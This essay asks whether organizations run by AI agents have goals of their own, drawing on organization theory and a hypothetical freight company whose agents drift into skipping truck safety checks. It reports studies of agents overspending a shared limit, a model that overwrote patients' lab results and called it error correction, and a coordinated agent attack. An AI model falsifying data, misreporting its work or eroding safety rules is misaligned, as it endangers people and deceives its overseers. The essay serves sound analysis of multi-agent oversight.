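# Do AI-Run Organizations Have Goals, or Is That Reification?

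## What it means to say that an AI-run organization wants something

An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or other body in which AI agents, each with a different role, make most or all of the decisions. Such an organization may keep moving in a direction that nobody chose, and people then tend to say that it "wants" something. There is still disagreement about whether that description is literal or a figure of speech, and philosophers and organization theorists were arguing about the same question for human firms long before AI.

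*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that groups of AI agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". It is easy to accept that a group can have capabilities its members lack, since four people can carry a piano that none of them could lift alone, but much harder to agree that it can have goals its members lack. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) says that groups of AI agents may have motivational states distinct from those of their members, and its examples of such groups include fully automated firms. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes the related argument that a system can function as an agent to a high degree because of the way its parts interact, even when the parts are much simpler.

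Hammond and colleagues called their discussion speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. In August 2026, Anderson argued in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that events had since confirmed their warning, citing among other cases the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face. But Anderson gives two readings of that incident, treats them as overlapping, and does not choose between them. Contact with the group may have made each agent worse, or the group may itself have been an agent, and a worse one than its members.

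### The terms

Fully AI-run organizations are still mostly plans and thought experiments. In *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, Benedict (2025) imagined a trading organization whose AI agents find new markets and buy controlling stakes in companies, while its human owners stay anonymous and uninvolved. In *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, Gil (2026) reported that the startup Skyfall AI is pursuing a more modest version. It plans to buy a small software or e-commerce business for up to $1 million and have its AI run much of the business, with less and less human involvement.

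A *member agent* is one AI agent filling one role in an AI-run organization. Members need not be different AI models. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "agent" for a single language model given a role by its prompt, the text that instructs it. In the AI consultancy they built, the research director and the web-search intern could be the same model with different prompts.

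The *principal* is the human or body on whose behalf the organization is supposed to act. For a small business that is usually the owner, and for a public agency it might be a legislature. Researchers commonly define alignment by reference to the principal. Hammond and colleagues, for example, define an AI system as aligned when it acts according to its principal's values and preferences.

A *goal* is a condition that a system acts to bring about, changing its means when circumstances change. The usual example is a chess program. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that a program that reliably moves toward checkmate, whatever its opponent plays, shows goal-directed behavior, whether or not it "wants" to win. A falling rock also reaches the ground predictably, but it has no goal, because it does not try to get around a table in its way. The definition does not require feelings or consciousness,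 so asking whether an organization wants something means only, here, asking whether it has a goal in this sense.

*Drift* is a lasting movement of an organization's conduct away from what its principals intend. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes a familiar way this can happen. A company splits its main goal into smaller ones and assigns them to departments, and some departments then gain enough power to turn the whole company toward ends unlike the original ones. But an organization can drift without acquiring any new goal, so evidence of drift does not settle whether AI-run organizations have goals.

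*Reification* is the mistake of treating an abstraction or a summary as a thing with powers of its own. For example, a newspaper might report that the market lost its nerve when many traders sold shares for various reasons. A reader who thought the market had a nerve of its own, apart from those traders' decisions, would be reifying it. But people can use such language without making this mistake. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) that people routinely talk about what a country wants or what strategy a company is pursuing, usually mean it as an approximation, and can still make useful predictions with it.

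### A freight company that skips its safety checks

The running example is a made-up freight company run by four AI agents. The pricing agent quotes prices and delivery times to customers, the fleet agent assigns trucks to jobs, and the safety agent has each truck checked before it leaves. The manager agent settles conflicts among the other three and reports to the human owner, who has asked for punctual, safe and profitable deliveries.

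For the first few weeks, every truck gets its check. Then the pricing agent finds that customers pay extra for a narrow delivery window, and it sells more of them. The fleet agent plans tighter turnarounds to meet those windows. The safety agent can postpone a check on a truck that passed one recently, and as requests pile up, it grants most of them. The manager agent sees punctuality and profit rising and changes nothing. After six months, a third of the trucks leave unchecked. No prompt or message in the company contains an instruction to skip checks, and the owner would be appalled to find out.

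This is plainly drift. If it involves a goal, something like keeping the trucks moving is a better candidate than skipping checks, which would be a means to it. Nothing in the story suggests that any part of the company aims to leave brakes unchecked as an end in itself.

We can apply the definition of a goal by considering what would happen if the owner forbade all postponements. If the checks come back and the trucks leave later, the earlier pattern looks like a side effect of a loose rule. But if the fleet agent starts splitting long trips into short ones that require no check, and the manager agent reclassifies half the fleet as vehicles on trial once the owner forbids this too, then the means keep changing while the trucks keep moving, which meets the definition. It would still be unclear whose goal this is, since the fleet agent alone might be pursuing it, with the others going along.

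Experiments have produced cases similar to both the innocent and the less innocent version. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a customer-service department in which AI agents in five roles, such as billing and retention, dealt with the same customer in turn. Each could pay compensation up to a local limit, a finance agent reviewed larger requests, and the total for one customer had to stay under a shared cap. The total exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, including at least one with each of the ten AI models tested. Under stronger performance pressure, the agents paid out more and checked the payment history less often.

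Ma and colleagues classify this as an interaction failure, meaning that contact between roles helps cause a breach of an organization-wide rule. They do not attribute a goal of overspending to the department. After an AI repair agent changed the workflow's controls, but not the models or the task, the total stayed under the cap in all 20 new runs. One would expect this result if the overspending were a side effect. It is weak evidence against a goal, though, because a control that cannot be bypassed would also stop a group that was trying to overspend, and the retest used only one model.

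The other possibility is that a single member is responsible. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) put lone agents into 40 simulated jobs, some of them in logistics, where a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. In one job the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but its database held only 30. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the 25 patients who had narrowly missed the cut-off and said it was correcting data errors. The share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero to 62.8 percent across 12 models, and violations were common even when the instructions stated the target without ordering the agent to reach it. A fleet agent with a punctuality target could behave like this on its own, in which case the skipped checks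 at the freight company could be explained without a theory of organizations.

### Four meanings of "the organization's goal"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the phrase "the organization's goal", which can refer to four different things.

Saying that an AI-run organization wants something can mean that its principals set that goal. The freight company's owner wants punctual, safe and profitable deliveries, and someone who calls this the company's goal is describing what the owner wants. The company's conduct may or may not serve that goal.

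Saying that an AI-run organization wants something can also mean that its instructions contain a goal. Suppose the manager agent's prompt is to maximize on-time deliveries while following the safety policy. That wording may express the owner's intention badly. The owner asked for safe deliveries, and a policy that allows postponed checks only loosely matches that request. The mission of Benedict's imagined trading organization, to maximize return on investment, would be a written goal of the same kind.

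An organization's goal can also be one that its members share. If all four agents act to get deliveries out on time, punctuality is a shared goal, and an observer could establish this by studying the agents one at a time. Shen and colleagues include such a goal when they define an AI organization as agents in different roles who communicate and work together toward a common goal. Members may also share a goal that the owner never set. If each of the four agents had separately come to prefer closing tasks quickly over closing them properly, the company would drift, and their shared goal would be enough to explain the drift.

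Last, the phrase can mean that the organization itself has a goal, a condition it acts to bring about even though none of its members has that goal. Hammond and colleagues write that it would be unreasonable to model a single termite as having the goal of building a mound, yet one could predict the colony's behavior very well using that goal. Their AI example is a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only increases engagement or filters out content that users dislike, but the group systematically shifts the users' political views. At the freight company, the pricing agent might pursue revenue, the fleet agent a workable schedule, the safety agent compliance with its own rules, and the manager agent fewer conflicts. If the company nevertheless kept finding new ways to keep its trucks moving, someone might say that keeping them moving is the company's own goal.

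Only this last meaning is in dispute. Nobody denies that owners have intentions, that prompts contain instructions, or that several agents can pursue the same thing. But it is easy to confuse the meanings. A person may observe that every agent in the company is working toward punctuality and conclude that the company will resist attempts to slow it down, which does not follow.

Hammond and colleagues hold that a group's objectives *supervene* on those of its members, which means that the group's objectives cannot differ unless the members' objectives differ too. They are not proposing a separate entity that exists in addition to the four agents. The disagreement is over whether there is still a goal to attribute to the whole once an observer has described the members and their dealings with one another.

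### The rival answers, and why an overseer might care

Individualists hold that only members have goals, so "the company wants to keep its trucks moving" is at best shorthand for what the four agents want and do. Social scientists call the rule behind this view methodological individualism. Eliminativists go further and say that explanations should drop group agents and refer only to members. On the coalition view, a firm's objectives are the changing terms of a bargain among members who want different things, and the skipped checks are part of the current settlement among the pricing, fleet and safety agents. Group-agent realists hold that some groups are literally agents, because their organization lets them form and act on attitudes that nobody could infer from the members one by one. Others take what philosophers call the intentional stance. They predict what a system will do by assuming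 that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires, and they count a goal as real wherever such predictions succeed. Jørgensen and colleagues apply this approach to groups of AI agents.

All of these answers also face the doubt that AI agents may not have goals themselves. If they do not, an individualist who attributes the goal to the company's members instead of the company is still attributing it to something that has no goals.

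The answers point to different repairs for an overseer, such as the owner or an outside auditor. If the fleet agent is causing the trouble, the owner can replace it. If the skipped checks are the terms of a bargain, the owner can change the terms, for instance by giving the safety agent a veto that the manager agent cannot override. If the goal is the company's own, a new fleet agent may soon behave like the old one, because the other three agents and the company's records would steer it toward the same behavior. Inspection may also be harder in that case. Hammond and colleagues caution that techniques for finding a single agent's goals, such as examining a model's internal workings, might not carry over easily to a group's goals.

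The overseer has a reason to examine the whole organization whichever answer is right. Shen and colleagues compared teams of AI agents with the same model working alone, and found that the teams served business goals better but followed the model developer's published standards of behavior less closely. They conclude that alignment "does not compose by default." An owner who has tested all four agents separately has therefore not yet tested the company as a whole. Because the result concerns what the teams produced, both individualists and believers in group agents can accept it.

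## The individualist objection: only members have goals

An individualist can accept that four agents may run a dangerous freight company even though each passes its own tests. The individualist objects when someone explains the danger by saying that the company wanted its trucks to keep moving. One agent sold the narrow delivery windows and another let trucks leave unchecked, each for its own reasons, and the individualist thinks an explanation that omits those reasons is at best incomplete.

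### Weber on what a corporation is

The economist Joseph Schumpeter coined the phrase "methodological individualism" in 1908, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* credits the theory to his teacher, the sociologist Max Weber. In *Definition of Sociology*, a passage from the 1922 book *Economy and Society*, Weber reserves the word "action" for behavior to which the person behaving attaches a meaning. We can understand that a woodcutter is chopping wood just by watching, but to explain why, we also need the motive, which might be to earn a wage, lay in firewood or work off a rage. Weber wanted sociology to supply this second kind of understanding. He held that only individuals act in his sense, and that for sociological purposes "there is no such thing as a collective personality which 'acts'." A sociologist therefore has to treat states and corporations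 as results and arrangements of what individual people do.

Weber accepted that lawyers may treat a corporation as a person with rights and duties, and that sociologists may begin by asking what an office does for the whole, since they sometimes have no other way to find out which actions need explaining. But he warned sociologists not to overrate such concepts and "reify" them. He also saw that the idea of a collective can have powerful effects, because people act on the belief that a state exists and that its laws bind them.

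The same could happen at the freight company. If the manager agent wrote in a shared log that the company puts punctuality first, and the other three agents read this before every decision, the sentence would help cause the skipped checks. On Weber's account, the cause would be four agents acting on an idea of the company rather than the company acting on a goal of its own.

Weber stopped at individuals because we can understand people's motives, whereas we can only observe regularities in cells. He conceded that for termite colonies, which Hammond and colleagues use as their example of a group with a goal, the best anyone can manage for now is often an account of what each type of insect does for the colony. His case for explaining an organization through its members therefore depends on our being able to understand those members, which we can't take for granted with AI agents.

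### Popper and Watkins on where explanation ends

The philosopher Karl Popper and his student J. W. N. Watkins made individualism a rule for all social explanation. *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered* (Lukes, 1968) quotes Popper as writing that we should always understand institutions as resulting from individuals' decisions, actions and attitudes, and should "never be satisfied by an explanation in terms of so-called 'collectives'."

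Watkins stated the rule more exactly by distinguishing "half-way" from "rock-bottom" explanations. Explaining inflation by full employment is half-way, though it may be perfectly true. A rock-bottom explanation deduces the large-scale event from statements about individuals' dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations with one another. Those statements need not name the individuals and can describe typical dispositions.

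Individualists can account for outcomes that nobody chose. The economist Friedrich Hayek, who held a similar view, described how a path forms in a wood. Each walker takes the easiest route and makes it slightly easier for the next, until an unplanned path forms. Watkins (1957), in *Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences*, insisted that plans often fail and that even successful ones almost always have important effects that nobody anticipated. The freight company's unchecked trucks could be the result of a similar process, or they could be the terms of a bargain among the agents, as Cyert and March's theory of the firm would suggest. Either way, drift alone is no evidence against individualism.

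Popper, however, had given up Weber's reason for the rule. He held that social science looks for causes, just as physics does, and denied that understanding motives plays any special role in it. But if only causes matter, there is no obvious reason why explanations must end with individuals rather than with institutions or brains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics concluded that Popper's rule of method was really a claim about what exists. Bulle (2025), in *What Is Methodological Individualism?*, instead locates the break with the original doctrine in Watkins's work and counts Popper among those who carried that doctrine forward.

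### What groups consist of, and what explains them

Much of the later argument depends on separating two claims. The ontological claim is that a group consists only of individuals and the relations among them. The explanatory claim is that any explanation of what a group does must end in facts about individuals. Watkins did not keep them apart, and began the definition of the explanatory rule by stating that the ultimate constituents of the social world are individual people. Lukes calls that statement a truism, and few people on any side of the dispute would reject it.

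The explanatory claim does not follow from the ontological one, because knowing what something is made of doesn't settle which description of it explains its behavior. Violent crime fell sharply in the United States in the 1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this decline as an example, supposing that it happened entirely because there were fewer young men. Individuals committed every crime for their own motives, so the ontological claim holds, but a researcher who learned all those motives might understand the decline no better.

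The political theorists Christian List and Kai Spiekermann (2013) specified three conditions under which a higher-level explanation is the right one: an observer can describe the system both at the level of individuals and as a whole, many different arrangements of individuals can produce the same property of the whole, and the causal relation holds whichever of those arrangements is in place. Their example is the hypothesis that democracies do not go to war with one another. Countries can be democratic in so many ways that a description of particular citizens would not reveal the connection between democracy and peace.

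Suppose checks lapse in every freight company that sells narrow delivery windows and lets its safety agent postpone checks, whichever AI models fill the roles and however they reason. The policy would explain the lapses, while a record of one safety agent's reasoning on a given day would explain only what happened that day.

A postponement policy is a feature of the company but not a goal, so someone can reject the explanatory claim, explain the lapses by the company's structure, and still hold that the company has no goals. But the ontological claim does not establish that only members have goals. Hammond and colleagues accept that a group's objectives supervene on its members' objectives, yet they still attribute objectives to groups. Daniel Little, in Understanding Society's *Methodological individualism today* (2012), finds only the ontological claim unequivocally plausible, and observes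 that it leaves room for satisfactory explanations in which one social fact causes another.

### The reification charge, step by step

The general rule of method does not decide whether organizations have goals, so the reification charge needs a separate argument, which goes as follows.

1. Only something that represents its situation and chooses what to do about it can have a goal.
2. In an organization, only the members represent and choose.
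3. So the organization has no goal of its own.
4. So "the firm wants X" either summarizes the members' attitudes or names nothing.

The argument is aimed only at a goal that belongs to the organization and to none of its members.

The first premise requires more than the definition of a goal, which does not mention representing or choosing. A chess program arguably meets both standards, since it represents the board and selects among moves. A termite colony might meet only the definition. Anyone who thinks the definition is enough will reject the first premise, and will not need to find anything like a mind in the freight company to say that it has goals.

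The second premise, that only members represent and choose, needs a defense even though it looks obvious at first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes the dominant picture in much of English-speaking philosophy, on which beliefs and intentions are features of individual minds or brains, and groups seem to have no mind or brain. But a believer in group agents can answer that the freight company represents its fleet in a shared schedule and chooses through the manager agent's rulings, much as a person sees and chooses through a brain. An individualist then has to explain why this does not count, and repeating the premise would assume the conclusion.

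The last step has a smaller problem. If the four agents want four different things, and none of them wants to keep the trucks moving, then "the company wants to keep its trucks moving" would be a bad summary of what they want. It might still be a good summary of the combined result of their separate wants and dealings. Individualists should therefore let the phrase summarize the members' conduct as well as their attitudes. They also need to explain, in terms of the members, any case in which the company finds new means after the owner blocks the old ones.

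### What "the company wants speed" hides

Whether or not the charge works as a proof, it identifies a real and expensive mistake. The owner might notice the unchecked trucks, conclude that the company wants speed, and stop selling narrow delivery windows. Requests to postpone checks would fall, and for a while every truck would be checked. But if a mechanic then fell ill and a backlog built up, trucks would start leaving unchecked again, even though nobody was in a hurry.

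The owner could have found the reason in the logs. The safety agent's instructions say to clear its queue by the end of the day, and approving a postponement clears a request faster than arranging a check. So the safety agent let the checks lapse, though it has no interest in speed. The owner needed to change one instruction, but the phrase "the company wants speed" had directed attention to the wrong agent and the wrong motive.

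The social theorist Jon Elster found the same error in Marxist explanations that "postulate a purpose without a purposive actor." A typical one held that capitalists keep a reserve of unemployed workers to hold wages down. Low wages may well suit capitalists as a class, but a firm that stops hiring while another worker would still be profitable forgoes that profit, and most of the benefit of lower wages goes to its rivals. The interest of the class therefore gives no single firm a reason to hold back. An observer makes the same error by reasoning from "punctuality is good for the company" to "the fleet agent will try to be punctual."

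But looking only at individuals can also mislead. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe pointed out that a belief can be stable in a population without being stable in anyone. If a tenth of the people lose their faith each year and an equal number find it, the overall level of belief stays the same. Likewise, the share of trucks leaving the depot unchecked could hold steady at a third while the safety agent was strict one day and lenient the next, so a person looking for a fixed disposition in the agent would not find one.

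### Lukes on the bank teller and the bank

The best-known objection to individualism is that nobody can describe what individuals do without referring to institutions. Lukes arranges descriptions of individuals by how much society they presuppose. Descriptions of brain states and genes presuppose none. Descriptions of aggression and gratification presuppose consciousness but no institution, those of cooperation, power and esteem presuppose some social setting, and those of voting and saluting presuppose particular institutions.

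Lukes borrows an example from the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum, in which a Martian sees one person mark a piece of paper that another has passed through some iron bars. The Martian understands the action once told that a bank teller is certifying a withdrawal slip. If individualists forbid descriptions that presuppose institutions, they rule out this explanation and most others that ordinary people and sociologists give. If they allow such descriptions, Lukes sees no point in a rule that lets us mention "the bank-teller but not the bank," since describing someone as a teller already presupposes the bank.

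The objection is at least as strong for AI-run organizations. The statement "The safety agent postponed a check" presupposes a safety policy and an agent with the authority to relax it. Without these, we can say only that a language model produced the word "approved". When one model fills several roles, as it could in Shen and colleagues' consultancy, an observer can tell the members apart only by the prompts that describe their places in the organization.

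Individualists reply that they never meant to exclude rules and relations. Watkins allowed a rock-bottom explanation to include relations among individuals, and held that the social environment that frustrates a person consists, apart from physical things, of other people with their habits, loyalties and rivalries. Weber thought a sociologist had to know what an official or an entrepreneur does before asking why anyone does it. *The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism* accordingly describes Lukes as treating individualist explanation as a linguistic problem about which terms it may contain. Lukes had anticipated part of this reply and was puzzled that anyone would call a doctrine that allows so much individualism.

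Lukes is right about individualists who hope to explain the freight company without mentioning its policies. But the reification argument doesn't require leaving policies out, because an explanation can mention a bank without attributing desires to it. In the Martian's case, the bank enters the explanation as a set of rules that the teller knows and follows. However, once individualists accept this generous version of their view, which allows rules, roles and records into the explanation, it is fair to ask whether some arrangement of them would amount to a goal of the company's own. Individualists can no longer dismiss that question as a breach of method.

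### Two recent forms of the sceptical case

In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) argues against the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, the leading defenders of group agency. Spiegel starts from the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's account of how human cooperation evolved. Early humans learned to pursue a common goal with a partner, such as hunting an antelope, with each knowing both roles. Much later, their descendants learned to follow the shared norms of groups too large for all members to know one another. People who run to the same shelter in a storm do neither, since each only wants to get out of the rain. In Spiegel's view, both kinds of cooperation consist of individuals synchronizing their intentions, and neither requires a further entity that has intentions.

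List and Pettit say that treating a group as one agent often gives a simpler explanation of its behavior. Spiegel answers that simplicity is a practical convenience, and compares talk of groups to thermodynamics, which is simpler than the statistical mechanics of particles but reduces to it entirely. The comparison helps Spiegel less than it seems to, because few people conclude from this reduction that gases have no temperature. If a group's goal related to its members as temperature relates to particles, the goal would still be real even though it reduced entirely to them.

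List and Pettit also argue that we need group agents in order to assign responsibility when no individual can be singled out. Spiegel's example is the penalty of about five billion dollars that a US regulator imposed on Facebook for privacy violations. Spiegel says that in practice a penalty always falls on individuals, and often on the wrong ones, such as an employee who knew nothing and loses a job when profits drop. Spiegel would prefer transparent structures that settle in advance which people are answerable. This is a strong point about fairness, and perhaps about deterrence, but it concerns whom we should punish, and a group might have a goal even if punishing it were pointless.

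Spiegel's positive account fits the freight company poorly. It requires at least one intention that all the members share, even if it is just the wish to belong to the group, and the four agents may share none. They may be more like the people running for shelter. The sceptical half of the case applies more easily, since it depends only on whether a description of the agents and their dealings leaves any of the company's conduct unexplained.

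A sceptic more moderate than eliminativists such as Moen can accept that groups exist. Botting, in *Collectives as Theoretical Entities*, holds that a term for a group refers to something real if we can manipulate that thing. By that standard the freight company is real, since its owner can sell it, reorganize it or close it. But Botting denies that a group is an agent, because it has no beliefs or intentions in its own right, and all its properties reduce to properties of its members. The last step of the reification argument overlooks this option. In "the firm wants X", the words "the firm" can name a real thing even if "wants X" only summarizes what its members want and do.

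Botting adds that individuals are irreducible in a way that groups are not, because no part of an individual has beliefs or intentions. That would explain why an observer might reduce a committee's goal to the goals of its members but cannot reduce a person's goal in the same way. It does not show that a whole cannot have goals of its own if its parts have goals. The argument also assumes that the members have goals to which the group's apparent goal could be reduced. If the four agents at the freight company turned out to have no goals, Botting could no longer use this contrast to deny that the company had one.

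## The firm as a coalition: Cyert, March and Simon on organizational goals

Individualists need to explain how a firm whose members want different things can still behave predictably. Richard Cyert and James March gave the best-known explanation in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), a study of how businesses set prices and divide up resources. They wrote, "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." But they wanted to predict what firms would do, and were less interested than Popper or Watkins in laying down a rule of method.

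Economists usually predicted business decisions by assuming that a firm maximizes its profit. Anyone who denies that firms have goals has to replace this assumption. Cyert and March saw this, and Linder and Foss note in *Microfoundations of Organizational Goals* (2018) that they regarded making sense of organizational goals as the central problem for any theory that predicts business decisions. They couldn't substitute a goal that all the members share, because they thought unresolved conflict was too obvious in real firms for a theory of consistent goals to be much use.

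### How a bargain can do the work of a goal

Their solution was to treat the firm as a coalition of people, such as managers, workers and owners, who want different things and cooperate on terms they have negotiated. March had introduced the idea in a 1962 paper, *The Business Firm as a Political Coalition*. It describes the executive as a political broker who cannot end the conflict among these people just by paying everyone and getting them to agree on one overriding goal.

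Members join and stay in the coalition in return for what Cyert and March called side payments. These include money, personal treatment, authority and, above all, commitments about policy. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to build up strategy and organizations rather than finance and accounting. That promise also changes what kind of school it will be. For this reason, Cyert and March called side payments the central process by which a firm's goals get specified, rather than a way of sharing out a fixed prize. Gibbons adds that people inside a firm often cannot write enforceable contracts about future decisions, so they compensate one another with policies instead.

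At the freight company, the pricing agent might win the right to sell narrow delivery windows by agreeing to sell none on Mondays, when the fleet agent is short of trucks. The safety agent might accept this in return for authority to hold back any truck more than ten years old. The company would then have a policy on deliveries and trucks that none of the agents would have drawn up alone.

A firm could not function if its members constantly renegotiated this bargain. INFLIBNET's *Organisational Goals*, a teaching text on the theory, lists several things that keep it stable: each department's share of the budget, a clear delegation of authority, and a record of the firm's past goals and whether it met them. Augier's *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School* describes how a firm also keeps its experience in standard operating procedures. A solution that worked once becomes the routine response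 to similar problems, and members keep using it until the results disappoint them.

Experience also moves the targets themselves. Cyert and March proposed that a firm sets each new target as a weighted average:

*new target = a × old target + b × own latest result + c × comparable firms' latest result*, where *a + b + c = 1*.

This rule can make a target drift. Suppose the freight company starts with a target of checking 100 percent of its trucks, ignores other companies' results, and gives its old target a weight of 0.8 and its latest result a weight of 0.2. If it falls five points short of the current target every month, the target drops by one point a month and reaches 88 percent after a year. The shortfall stays the same throughout, and no agent ever proposes checking fewer trucks.

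Even a stable bargain leaves much of the conflict in place. Cyert and March called the result a "quasi-resolution" of conflict, and Gaba and Joseph (2023), in *Content and process*, review how firms achieve it. A firm divides its decisions among departments, so that each deals with a few problems and can ignore most of the others. Its decision-makers also attend to goals one at a time, turning to the next once performance on the last is good enough. Both practices leave the goals inconsistent but spare people from having to confront the inconsistency.

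Spare resources, which Cyert and March called organizational slack, also help. If the freight company owns two more trucks than it needs, the fleet agent can meet its delivery windows while the safety agent has other trucks in the workshop. If the owner sells the two spares to save money, the agents will be in conflict, though none of them has changed. An outsider who saw checks lapse that month might think the company had begun to care less about safety.

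### Two targets and three plans

Such a firm can be predictable without having a consistent goal. Suppose the freight company has two targets: at least 95 percent of deliveries on time, and a cost of no more than $10 a delivery. The fleet agent is responsible for punctuality and the pricing agent for cost, because its quotes have to cover it. At the end of each month, each agent checks its own number and does nothing if it has met its target. If it has missed the target, it looks for a plan that would meet it, and the manager agent puts that plan into effect.

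| Plan | Deliveries on time | Cost per delivery | Who looks for a new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | $12 | Pricing agent |
| B | 90% | $9 | Fleet agent |
| C | 95% | $10 | Nobody |

At first the company has only two plans, A and B. It starts with A, which delivers on time but costs too much, so the pricing agent looks for something cheaper and finds B. Under B costs are acceptable, but one delivery in ten is late, so the fleet agent brings back A. The company keeps alternating between the two, month after month.

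Anyone who knows the company's two targets, its division of labor and its current plan can predict the next plan every time. An observer might instead assume that the company ranks its plans in one fixed order and always picks the best one available. If the observer decides that the company prefers A, or that it prefers B, half the predictions will be wrong. If the observer decides that the company is indifferent, they can't predict next month's plan at all.

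The observer could not save the idea of a single preference by saying that the company likes variety, because the company would stop switching plans if it found plan C. Suppose one of the agents comes across C while looking for a replacement for A or B. C just meets both targets, so neither agent has any reason to look further, and the company stays with it.

The search stops at C because C is good enough, even if it isn't the best plan. A plan D might deliver 98 percent on time for $8, but the company would never find it, because it searches only when it misses a target. Herbert Simon, who worked with Cyert and March at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, called this *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that meets one's standards.

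If the company also adjusts its targets to its results, it may settle for less than C. With the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 used above, several rounds of A and B would lower the punctuality target to between 93 and 94 percent and raise the cost target to between $10.33 and $10.67. Plans A and B would still each miss one target, so the company would keep alternating between them. But a plan that delivered 94 percent on time for $10.30 would now satisfy both agents, even though it would have missed both original targets.

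Real firms seem to be somewhat more orderly than this. Gaba and Joseph report that researchers testing for sequential attention found that firms reacted to poor performance on a less important goal only when they were doing well enough on a more important one. If the freight company put punctuality strictly first, the pricing agent could choose only among plans that delivered 95 percent on time. It would have to reject B, and the company would stay with A, at $12 a delivery, until someone found C. An observer who assumed a fixed order of priorities would predict this correctly. The alternation therefore occurs only when neither agent has to respect the other's target, and a firm with a fixed order of priorities is easier to describe as having goals of its own. Gaba and Joseph caution, however, that the research on priorities rests on the strong assumption that a firm's order of priorities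 is stable and that nobody inside the firm disputes it.

Gaba and Greve found that airlines responded more strongly to safety problems when profits were low, even though replacing aircraft models with poor safety records costs money. Their explanation is that a firm failing on both safety and profit may not survive, and that decision-makers then give priority to whatever survival seems to require. Survival could look like a goal of the airline's own, but its managers also have their own reasons to keep it in business, including their jobs. The AI agents at the freight company might have no such reasons, so its owner should not assume that low profits will make them more careful about brakes.

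### Simon's alternative: a goal as a set of constraints

In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), as Linder and Foss summarize it, Simon argued that organization theory cannot do without the notion of an organizational goal, but that the notion easily leads people to reify the organization as a single actor. To avoid this, Simon proposed a different view of goals. A decision usually has to satisfy several requirements at once, and he held that the whole set, rather than any one of them, is best called the decision's goal.

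At the freight company, an acceptable plan might have to deliver 95 percent on time, cost at most $10 a delivery, keep drivers within their legal hours and have every truck checked before it leaves. Which of these we call the goal is partly a matter of convenience. If the owner asks for the cheapest plan that delivers 95 percent on time, low cost looks like the goal and punctuality like a constraint on it. If the owner instead asks for the most punctual plan that costs at most $10 a delivery, the roles are reversed, though the company may well run the same trucks on the same roads.

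Simon attached these constraints to roles. A human dispatcher may take the job only for the wage and not care about road safety, yet still plan routes within the legal driving hours because the job requires it. Personal motives explain why the dispatcher took the job, but they affect the routes only indirectly. So we can identify a firm's goals, in Simon's sense, by listing the requirements that govern decisions in each role. We don't have to find anyone who wants all of them, or suppose that the firm does.

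*Intraorganizational Decision Processes Influencing the EDP Staff Budget*, an early field study, gives this account some support. It followed several managers whose decisions affected the salary budget of an electronic data processing department. The researchers saw less bargaining than the behavioral theory of the firm had led them to expect. Analyzing the constraints on each manager's strategy still let them trace how organizational goals entered the managers' decisions. The study covered one budget in one organization, so it cannot show that bargaining is generally rare. It does suggest that people can keep carrying out an old bargain with little visible new bargaining.

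Simon's account also describes some drift more precisely than an account based on wants. When the safety agent starts granting most requests for postponement, one of the company's constraints weakens. The company's goal has then changed in Simon's sense, although no agent wants anything new. Constraints can also get lost when a manager divides a task among several agents.

In his earlier book *Administrative Behavior*, Simon described organizations as systems of cooperative behavior whose members are expected to direct their conduct toward the organization's objectives. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations*, an essay on that book, objects that this assumes the coherence a manager hopes for without giving any reason to expect it. The later idea of constraints is open to a similar objection. We can't tell from a list of requirements on a delivery plan what happens when no known plan meets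 them all, as when the freight company has only A and B. For that we need to know who notices which failure and what they may do about it, which Cyert and March tried to describe. Gibbons treats the two approaches as complementary. Simon asked how organizations can be more rational than their members, and March asked why they are often less so.

### Do Cyert and March let organizational goals back in?

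Cyert and March said that collectivities have no goals, but then wrote about organizational goals at length. Augier describes the firm in their theory as an adaptive system that searches, learns and changes its procedures when results fall short of its aspirations, which sounds much like a system with a goal. A critic could fairly ask whether their theory relies on the organizational goals they had denied.

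The charge of reification is easy to answer for a single target. When we say that the freight company tries to deliver 95 percent on time, we mean that its fleet agent checks the number and searches for another plan when it is too low. The target may have outlasted several fleet agents, since it is written into the role, but that makes it a goal in the company's instructions, and nobody disputes that organizations have goals of that kind.

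The pair of targets is a harder case. No agent is trying to meet both, yet the company keeps changing its plans until it meets both. We might therefore say that meeting both is the company's own goal.

To test this, suppose that plan C, which meets both targets, has been in the company's files from the start. The fleet agent searches the files for a punctual plan and takes the first one it finds, which is A. The pricing agent searches for a cheap plan and takes B. Neither reads as far as C, so the company alternates between A and B forever. A system acting to meet both targets would have picked C. The company therefore does not have that goal, even though it would have stopped switching plans if it had happened on C. If the agents shared information and rejected any plan that failed either target, the company would be acting to meet both. It would then be an open question whether that goal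 belonged to the manager agent, to all four agents or to the company.

The critic is therefore about half right. Cyert and March did reintroduce targets and procedures for pursuing them, but they still denied that a firm has a consistent set of preferences of its own that explains all its decisions. Their theory allows a firm to acquire a goal of its own if its members coordinate closely enough, but gives reasons to think that many firms never acquire one.

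### Social actors and microfoundations

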